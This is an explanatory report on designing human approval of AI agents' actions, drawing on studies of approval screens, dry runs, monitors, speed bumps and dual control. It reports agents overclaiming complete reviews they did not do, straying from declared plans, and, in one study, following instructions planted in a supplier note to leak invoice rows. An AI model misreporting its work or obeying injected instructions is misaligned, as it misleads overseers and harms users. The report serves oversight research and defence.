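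Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models review jobs such as a security audit of a billing service, then compared the agents' final reports with records of what they had read. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file it was asked to review, even though reading one line of a file counted as reading it. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. "No dependencies found" on the engineer's screen could therefore mean that the agent searched everywhere or only two places out of ten.

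A stated plan is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four sets of tasks. On three of the sets, agents that wrote a plan and then worked step by step kept to its structure in only 22 to 45 per cent of runs. Departing from a plan can be sensible when the agent learns something new, but an approver who agreed to the plan has not agreed to whatever replaced it. People seem to question plans more readily than single commands, so it may help to show the plan alongside the command, provided that the approval applies only to the command that will run.

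A disclosure should draw on the recorded commands and results, and show the approver any entry that conflicts with the agent's account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 per cent of failed runs, something in the agent's record contradicted the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those cases.

### Dry runs

A dry run can show an approver what an action will do by trying it out without making its effects permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why reading the command is often not enough. The command "make clean" follows instructions stored in a project file, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

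Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment without network access. It records file changes, attempts to connect to other computers and the command's output, then gives an approver a summary. If the approver refuses, the system restores the earlier state. In the tests, the approver was another AI model, not a person. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless task that used the same request and command.

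| What the AI approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing observed ones, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands. Engineers would probably start to ignore alarms that were false so often. With observed effects, the approver could usually tell the dangerous command from its harmless twin. In one case, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The summary showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command without reading the code. In separate tests, the typical summary was short enough for a person to read, at under a kilobyte,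 or very roughly 150 words, compared with about 62 kilobytes for the full record.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied public reports of agents damaging files and concluded, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, that approval prompts show commands instead of effects. Their file system holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed before accepting the changes. The user can then review the net result of a session instead of judging hundreds of commands.

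However, a dry run shows only what happens during the trial. Wu and colleagues note that a tool may behave differently at another time or in another environment, and that nobody can roll back effects that leave the sealed environment. Even a perfectly accurate trial deletion of the storage volume would show the volume disappearing and every service still running, because the billing software will not try to read its records until 1 January.

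The term "dry run" can also mislead. Amazon's cloud service has a "DryRun" option for deleting a storage volume, but according to AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation, it checks only whether the requester has permission. Deletion also requires the volume to be detached, meaning no server is using it at the moment. An engineer who saw "Dry run passed" would learn only that the agent was allowed to delete the volume.

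### Dependency maps and records of origin

To find out what relies on the volume, the company needs a dependency map, a record of which systems use which others. *Blast Radius* (2026), which deals with changes to code, defines the reach of a change as everything within a chosen number of steps of it on such a map. The billing software is one step from the volume, the invoicing service is two, and the customers' account pages are three.

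Someone has to choose how many steps of dependency the approval screen shows. If five other systems rely on each system, one step covers 5 systems and three steps cover 155, which is far too many to check in a 4-minute review. The screen could name the systems one step away and any that customers use directly, and give only a count of the rest.

Maps can also be incomplete. In *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, Seedat (2026) explains that tools for tracing the effects of a change tend to follow either recorded connections or similarities in wording, and that each approach misses some effects. Seedat proposes combining them. In a small test on five changes to a payment system, each method found items that the other missed.

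Both methods could still miss the billing records. A map built from the past 60 days of activity would leave out a program that runs once a quarter, and a search for "billing" would not find a volume called vol-0417. A storage system log of which program wrote each file could identify the records, because it would show that the billing software wrote to vol-0417 on 1 October. The company has to keep such logs for longer than the interval between runs of its least frequent program.

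### What people approve when they see more

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether this kind of information changes people's decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the file with the copied rows and the user's restriction.

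The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, every participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. The first screen was a plain prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action.

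| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve, fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the fourth. Adding facts, without yet organising them, accounted for 22.5 of those points. This is unsurprising because two thirds of the harmful requests were of the report.csv kind, and a reviewer could not have recognised those violations from the plain prompt alone, however carefully they read it.

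Organising the facts accounted for the other 8.3 points, with 29 harmful approvals out of 120 instead of 39. After adjusting for differences between the participants and the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate the effect at -7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from -19.7 to 3.8. Organising the facts probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small increase in harmful approvals. With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless participants could have produced much of the difference. The time saved compared with the log, about 5 seconds, is also uncertain, but slightly less so.

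The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which is a more serious problem for anyone applying the percentages. About 1 in 200 of the company's permanent changes is wrong, so its engineers will probably look less closely than the volunteers did, whichever screen they use.

Reviewers also refuse more legitimate changes when they see the fuller screens. The company has about 2,000 permanent changes a year, of which about 10 are bad. At the study's rates, one reviewer with the plain prompt would approve five or six of the bad changes and refuse about 166 good ones. With the organised screen, the reviewer would approve two or three bad ones and refuse about 282 good ones. Stopping three more bad changes would therefore mean about 116 more needless refusals. That is well worth it for idle disks,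 but might not be for urgent repairs.

### Four principles for the screen

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles:

- Restate what the user wanted. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so that reviewers do not have to rely on memory.
- Tie the approval to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record instead of the agent's paraphrase, and any change after the review requires a new check.
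- Put the consequence together. One short statement joins the pending action to the earlier steps that matter, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.
- Keep every claim checkable. Reviewers can open the events behind each claim, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

The reviewer has to judge whether the action breaks the user's rule, so the screen never shows a verdict. Including one would also have spoiled the comparison with the log by giving one group an extra fact.

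The organised screen had no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the organised screen. The groups were tiny, but the billing volume is a case of this kind, because it matters only through a program that will use it weeks later to produce something else. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such chains, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation may work better.

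### Separating "violation" from "unknown"

The participants saw correct statements of the consequences. In a real company, software would have to work these out, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately. It tracks which files come from which others and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It first checks whether it has a complete trail for the action, and if not, it returns "unknown" without deciding whether the action breaks a rule. If the only results were "allowed" and "violation", missing evidence would have to count either as safe, which is how the company loses its billing records, or as a violation, which would fill the queue with false alarms.

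The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent), answered "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among 120 legitimate actions, it raised 5 false alarms and answered "unknown" twice. It did better on violations visible in the request itself (38 of 40 detected) than on those that depended on earlier steps (69 of 80). Without the links between files, it detected 48 of those 80. The cases were scripted variations on 24 templates, so they were less varied than the same number of unrelated cases would be.

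The researchers also let the monitor block both violations and unknowns in tests with two small AI models as agents. One agent then carried out 6 unauthorised actions in 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks (83.3 per cent) instead of 104. When the monitor had access to only part of the agent's activity, legitimate completions fell further, to 76.7 per cent. A company with patchy records should therefore expect many unknowns, and blocking them all would also stop legitimate work.

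Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a description of the missing evidence. This seems a good use of the company's three engineers, because software can block clear violations without their help, and a note such as "nobody has recorded what this volume holds" gives them something specific to find out.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check answers from a web-search agent. Each participant judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record of its steps and four using a redesigned display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new display listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question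 mark or a red cross, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent with the new display compared with 73, a difference of two decisions out of 48. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, both the speed and confidence differences are uncertain, and the speed difference could be due to chance.

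Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks repeated the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where the evidence was supposed to come from a trusted record, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised screen than with the log. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them cannot settle whether the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Still, it would be prudent to reserve ticks for facts confirmed by a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues also want a test of whether reviewers notice when the statement of consequences is wrong, since a confidently worded summary could cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent.

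Steps that look reasonable can also mislead an approver. In an earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three displays. Participants recognised only 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, against 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive, but reasoning like "no activity for 63 days, so delete" looks fine on a flowchart. Participants also wanted the display to distinguish information the agent could not find from information that contradicted its answer.

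Even people who check diligently may not check the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The company's engineer might open every link on the screen without asking whether another copy of the data exists. A good disclosure would direct the approver to the most important check.

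### The same deletion on a second screen

Following these principles, the company's integrator could replace the first screen with this one.

| Field | Second screen |
|---|---|
| Company rule | "Remove unused storage. Never delete the only copy of customer data." |
| Exact action | Permanently delete volume vol-0417 from the live system, with immediate erasure |
| Consequence | The billing software wrote these files on 1 October. Deleting them would destroy the billing records of 18,000 customers. |
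| What relies on it | The billing software (next run on 1 January), then the invoicing service, then customers' account pages |
| Possible loss | About €2 million, against a saving of €40 a month |
| Other copies | None in the backup catalogue |
| Unknown | Whether the old archive holds a copy; the inventory entry does not list the contents |
| Most useful check | Ask the head of billing whether another copy exists |
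| Choices | Refuse, ask the data owner, approve |

Each line would link to the log, catalogue or setting that supports it. The engineer would no longer have to guess that an idle disk might matter to billing, and could see that the saving would take more than 4,000 years to cover the loss. The engineer could use the third choice when neither yes nor no is justified yet.

A company with records this good could and should have its software apply the rule and block the deletion without asking anyone. The second screen is most useful when the records are incomplete. If the company had kept its storage logs for only 30 days, the screen could not show anything about billing or the 18,000 customers, and the lines for consequence and possible loss would both read "unknown". The engineer would still see that the deletion is permanent, that the catalogue lists no other copy and that nobody knows what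 the volume holds. Because the deletion would save only €40 a month, that is enough reason to refuse it until someone finds out.

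## Delays, prior judgements and contrary evidence

A screen that shows the billing records at risk helps only if the engineer reads it before pressing "approve", and after dozens of harmless requests the engineer may not. A cognitive speed bump is a step added to make the approver think before consenting, such as a delay or a required prior judgement. Researchers usually call it a cognitive forcing function. A company can also show the approver the evidence against an action, so that agreeing takes some thought.

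Both methods cost time and annoy people, and both have worked in some experiments and failed in others.

### Five speed bumps and their costs

| Speed bump | Mistake it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A forced wait before the AI's advice appears | Haste | Seconds on every request, including urgent ones |
| A judgement the approver records before seeing the AI's | Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees | The approver works without help, and may cling to a wrong first answer |
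| A required reason for approving | Inattention | Typing time, and a record that may later make the approver look careless |
| AI advice only on request | Anchoring | Approvers may skip advice they needed |
| Highlighted doubts | Inattention to a particular detail | Software has to find the doubts, and approvers may skim whatever it leaves unmarked |

A delay or other added step wastes time if it addresses the wrong mistake. A 30-second wait may prevent haste, but an engineer who doesn't know what a volume holds still won't know when the wait ends. A required reason is also easy to get around, because the engineer will soon be pasting "idle volume" into the box. If the deletion goes wrong, the company will then have a signed statement that the engineer considered it, even if the engineer did not.

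### The meal experiment

The usual starting point is an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

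Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. Others either waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, had to make their own choice before seeing it, or saw it only if they pressed a button. A comparison group had no AI.

| | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
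|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Speed bump | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The speed bumps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost on meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Participants with speed bumps still did much worse on those meals than participants who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the speed bumps lowered accuracy by a few points on the meals the AI got right (from 72 per cent to roughly 67). The three speed bumps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

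Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The average ratings support this only weakly, since participants found these designs more complex but did not like or trust the system significantly less. The pattern is clearer across individuals. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A manager who surveys the approvers and keeps the version they prefer may therefore be choosing the one that catches the fewest errors.

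The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among those who enjoy it less, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. However, both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient.

A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, compared with about 1 in 200 of the company's permanent changes. If the meal results carried over exactly, which they won't, speed bumps would catch about two more of the year's 10 bad permanent changes but cause about 100 more mistaken decisions on good ones. That trade-off is still worthwhile for permanent deletions, but it wouldn't be for the 72 shared changes.

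### Later tests, including failures

Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier research, describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three kinds of speed bump failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations among 373 participants. They were especially ineffective for people who dislike effortful thinking. Judging whether a patient may become violent is much harder than finding the rice on a plate, and a person told to think again may have no better basis for a decision the second time.

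Withholding part of the explanation has also had disappointing results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar, all with AI suggestions. Partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Withholding part of an explanation seems to be a mistake when people can check all of it quickly.

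Asking about assumptions looks more promising. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason to distrust popularity as a guide to what works.

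At least one test of highlighting had favourable results. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture in which participants used AI to write summaries of company profiles. The software could highlight the output in three colours: purple for text that matched the instructions or known sources, orange for text that might be untrue, and blue for things that the instructions mentioned but the output left out. One group saw all three colours ("full friction"), one saw two ("medium friction") and one saw none.

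The researchers judged medium friction the best balance because it led people to catch more errors and omissions without slowing them much. Stackpole gives no figures for either effect, so a company can't tell how much accuracy it would gain. Participants who had highlighting were no more likely to say it had made them more accurate. Renée Richardson Gosline, who led the work at MIT, takes this as a sign that people overrate their own ability to spot AI errors.

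Of the ways to slow a decision down, having people record their own judgement first has the strongest intuitive appeal, but a study in radiology shows its drawback. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that this method leaves people anchored in their own prediction when they interpret the AI's. That helps only if the person's first answer is better than the AI's, which is often true of a radiologist but probably not of an engineer guessing about a stranger's disk.

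Advice on request has a different weakness, because people may prefer not to know. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders using an AI system's predictions of default. Those who learned from an explanation that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An engineer with a daily target has a similar reason not to press a button labelled "show objections". The company can safely hide the agent's recommendation until an engineer asks for it, but it should show the evidence against that recommendation by default.

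Building these steps into the approval screen at least ensures that they happen, whereas a company cannot easily train people to take them unprompted. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes in one randomised trial, but that another researcher found no reduction among medical students trained in forcing strategies.

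### How explanations can backfire

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that is the best-known evidence against many organisations' assumption that an AI system which gives its reasons is easier to oversee. In spring 2024, researchers from Harvard Business School and other institutions had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Seventy-two of the screeners were experts connected with MIT Solve, and the others were mostly business students. They had about two and a half minutes to pass or fail each entry on five criteria.

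Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendations and written reasons. People working without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 73 per cent with the recommendations alone and 75 per cent when reasons were added. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from seeing the recommendations.

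GPT-4's explanations made a significant difference only when it recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds. People without AI passed 76 per cent of those entries. Advice without an explanation lowered that figure by about 20 percentage points, and advice with one lowered it by about 32. When the grounds were objective, explanations made no significant difference. Plausible explanations seem to persuade people most when there is least to check them against. Experts were swayed about as much as students.

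Successive versions of the research give slightly different answers on whether people who follow the AI more make better decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report on 3,002 decisions and find that people did better with AI than without, but that giving reasons brought no improvement over the advice alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version, recommendations without explanations improved decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel, while recommendations with explanations did not. Evaluators who saw reasons rejected more ideas that the panel would have advanced. The researchers say the explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The panel's opinion does not prove that the rejected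 ideas were good, but an approval process should avoid making people less likely to disagree with the AI when they are right.

Other experiments fit this account. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026), narrative explanations made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, with no meaningful gain in accuracy, however persuasive the explanations were. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people judging an AI system's advice on shift plans. When an explanation was present, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having the explanation, but it did not change how much advice they accepted.

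*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is a clear counter-example. It used questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. Those who saw the explanation still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. The explanations probably helped here because a test question contains everything needed to check the argument. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

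The mouse records from the Harvard experiment weakly support the same conclusion. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule GPT-4. They may have checked the stated fact and found it wrong, or been sceptical from the start.

An explanation such as "this volume appears to be a leftover from an earlier project and is unlikely to be needed" is therefore worse for the company than no explanation. A statement such as "No program has written to this volume since 1 October", with a link to the log, is worth showing because the engineer can check it in ten seconds.

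### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation persuades people of whatever it supports, a company could have software argue the other side as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school and could follow the arguments but mostly could not solve the problems, so they were in roughly the same position as an approver outside their own field. One AI model supplied the answers, half of them wrong, and a second wrote the arguments about them.

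| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Arguments in favour | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Only the two-sided arguments improved both figures. But the gap between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent could easily be chance, with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person. The two-sided arguments may also have confused people who needed no help. On problems that participants said they could solve at once, they judged the answer correctly 61.5 per cent of the time when shown both sides and 80 per cent when shown neither, though there were few such cases.

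An earlier test suggests that the evidence may matter more than the argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with help from ChatGPT. Seeing its supporting and refuting arguments side by side made them less likely to be misled by it than seeing one explanation. But people who saw both sides were not significantly more accurate than people who received only retrieved passages about the claim. Instructing ChatGPT to argue both sides evidently didn't guarantee that it would, since some participants got the right answer because it had reached the same conclusion in both columns.

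Showing the strongest case against an action probably requires the least reading of these methods, since the agent's proposal already contains the case in favour. A second model could search the logs and inventory for reasons to refuse and show the strongest one on the screen. It should work from the records, not the agent's summary, or it will miss whatever the agent overlooked.

### Evidence without a recommendation

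Evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, goes further by dropping the recommendation. As Holmberg and colleagues describe it, the system presents evidence for and against each of several hypotheses and leaves the choice to the person. For a storage volume, the hypotheses might be "nobody uses it", "something uses it rarely" and "nothing uses it, but the law requires the company to keep it". The system would not show the agent's preference for deleting the volume.

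Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this method in 2024. Participants who used it decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations, but they also ignored the AI slightly more often when it would have helped. There is little other evidence on the method. It also means more work for the approver, who has to weigh the evidence without a recommendation to start from.

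Doctors don't always welcome AI advice that stops short of a single recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) collected written comments from 158 respondents who had seen advice as a recommended treatment, as options to consider or as options to avoid. Several who saw options to consider were confused or uncomfortable, and one wrote: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 would have preferred to know what to do. Only seven respondents said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had received a single recommendation.

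These comments don't measure how well anyone treated the patient, and Buçinca's experiment suggests that disliking an approach doesn't mean it failed. Still, a definite recommendation that contradicts an expert's view can itself be contrary evidence, so evaluative AI may suit approvers who have no view of their own better than it suits experts who already have one.

### When the data sources disagree

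An AI system often draws on several sources, and approvers might examine its advice more closely when those sources conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Half the participants saw only the combined advice, and the other half also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

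When the two assessments disagreed, showing both to participants made almost no difference to how often they overruled wrong advice (about 46 per cent of the time with only the combined advice and 47 per cent with both assessments). When the assessments agreed, showing both reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overruled from 37.5 to 25 per cent, even though agreement carried no information about whether the advice was right. Participants also accepted more of the correct advice (80 per cent, up from 71), so their overall accuracy rose a little, but only because the AI was usually right.

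Both assessments came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Three green lines on the engineer's screen, "activity check passed", "dependency check passed" and "agent's review passed", could mislead in the same way if all three rely on the same 60 days of activity records. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict itself. Their own explanations had covered each source separately, so participants learned what the photographs and the specifications each indicated, but not why the two differed. Nobody has yet shown that the suggested approach works.

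Disagreement might also be a better warning in a real company than in this experiment, where the researchers deliberately made it uninformative. The model owner could check this by comparing past disagreements with past mistakes before showing disagreements on the screen.

### Where to put a speed bump, and how often

The company's engineers have time for a 30-second wait on reviews of permanent changes, but not on every review. The company's plan uses 352 of their 360 minutes a day, which leaves 8 minutes spare. Waiting on all 88 daily reviews would take 44 minutes. Waiting on only the 16 reviews of permanent changes (8 changes with two approvers each) would take all 8 spare minutes. A blank screen with a countdown would encourage engineers to check their messages. Less time is lost if they can read the records during the wait, as participants in the meal experiment could look at the photograph.

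La Rosa and Beretta warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that waits and similar steps may be useless or even harmful where time is critical, as in some clinical settings. The policy owner should exempt urgent security fixes from forced waits and protect them with some other safeguard.

The harder problem is habituation: people respond less to something they see repeatedly. La Rosa and Beretta mention it as a risk of badly designed or excessive friction, but nobody has established how many speed bumps an approver can meet before clicking through them. The experiments above lasted minutes or hours, and the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that attention can decline within a single session. Research on computer security warnings covers longer periods. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people's responses to app permission warnings for three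 weeks. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

With sixteen reviews a day among three engineers, each engineer would face five or six speed bumps a day, or more than 1,300 a year. That is probably too many. The company could keep them for permanent changes with a gap or a conflict in the records. If two of the eight changes qualified on a typical day, each engineer would face about one a day. This starting point is cautious but untested, and the policy owner should monitor how engineers use the step. If the median time spent on it falls from 50 seconds to 4, or if every recorded judgement for a month is "safe", the engineers have stopped using it to think. The company should then show it less often or change the question, because making it longer would only add to the irritation. Given the result of Ghosh and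 colleagues, the company should also avoid adding a second speed bump.

Approvers will also learn to skip objections if the model must object to every permanent change. It will object about 199 times for each change that is actually wrong, and most of those objections will be that somebody might need the data one day. It is better to let the model report that it found nothing specific, but "no objections" can reassure people as much as a green tick. The screen could instead list the records that the model searched and how far back they go.

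A manager can test for boilerplate in half an hour by taking ten recent objections, removing the volume names, shuffling them, and having an engineer match them to the ten requests. Guessing gets one right on average, so a score of two means the objections are boilerplate, while a score of eight means they are about particular volumes. The manager can also count how many objections name a record that the approver can open, and how many led anybody to refuse a change or ask the data owner about it. An objector that has not changed a decision in three months may have been given only good proposals, so the model owner should also run it on a few past mistakes to see whether it finds the reason each was wrong.

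### Choosing a speed bump for the storage volume

Suppose the engineer has only the first screen for vol-0417, which shows 63 idle days and a note that the agent found no dependencies.

A forced wait would give the engineer 30 seconds to look at that line. If a reason were required, the engineer would probably copy "idle for 63 days" from the request. If the engineer had to record a judgement first, an honest one would be "cannot tell", since nothing on the screen shows what the volume holds. That could still be useful if "cannot tell" is one of the choices and choosing it sends the request to the data owner. If the only choices were "delete" and "keep", the engineer would have to guess and might then defend the guess.

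The question about assumptions fits best, because the mistake is an assumption. The screen could require the engineer to complete the sentence "This deletion is safe only if...". For this volume, a good answer is "no program uses it less often than every 63 days". An engineer who writes that has a fair chance of thinking of quarterly and annual jobs. The agent should not draft the answer, since the engineer could accept the draft as easily as the deletion.

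The second model's objection could then appear below the answer: "The billing software wrote to this volume on 1 October. It runs every quarter, so 63 idle days are normal." The engineer can read this in a few seconds and check it in the storage log. It also explains why the activity record suggests that the volume is abandoned while the log suggests that it is part of a quarterly process, even though neither record is wrong.

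With only 30 days of storage logs, the model's objection would amount to "the data may still be needed", which is true of almost any disk. Making the engineer pause cannot supply the missing fact either. The policy owner should have decided beforehand that a request with such a gap goes to the data owner, so that the decision does not depend on how carefully one engineer thinks it through.

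## Requiring two people to approve

The company plans to have two engineers approve each of its 8 permanent changes a day, in the hope that one will notice what the other missed. The second approvals take about half an hour a day in total. Their value depends mostly on how often both engineers would make the same mistake, which depends on how the company sets up the second check.

### Forms of dual control

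Some rules require two people to act at once. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops anyone from acting alone out of malice or panic, but neither officer has to examine anything. A rule like this would protect the company against a rogue engineer, but not against an honest mistake about a disk.

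At banks, one employee, the maker, usually enters a payment and another, the checker, releases it. Citibank had three people do this in August 2020, when it meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. The maker, the checker and a senior approver all believed that setting one field in the payment software would keep the rest of the money inside the bank, but they needed to set three. If a company counts an AI agent as the maker and one engineer as the checker, only one person has approved the action.

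A second review can also be blinded or unblinded, depending on whether the second person can see the first person's verdict. An independent check is blinded and also requires the second person to work from the original evidence. Without that requirement, two engineers who cannot see each other's verdicts may still be reading the same agent-written summary.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70 per cent of bad proposals and misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, 9 per cent of bad proposals (0.3 × 0.3) get past both reviewers, and the pair catches 91 per cent. A third independent reviewer with the same catch rate would raise this to 97.3 per cent.

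Real reviewers tend to miss some of the same things. If each has a miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a bad proposal is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The correlation is 0 when the two reviewers miss proposals independently, and 1 when they always miss the same ones.

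| Correlation between misses | Both miss | The pair catches | Gain from the second reviewer |
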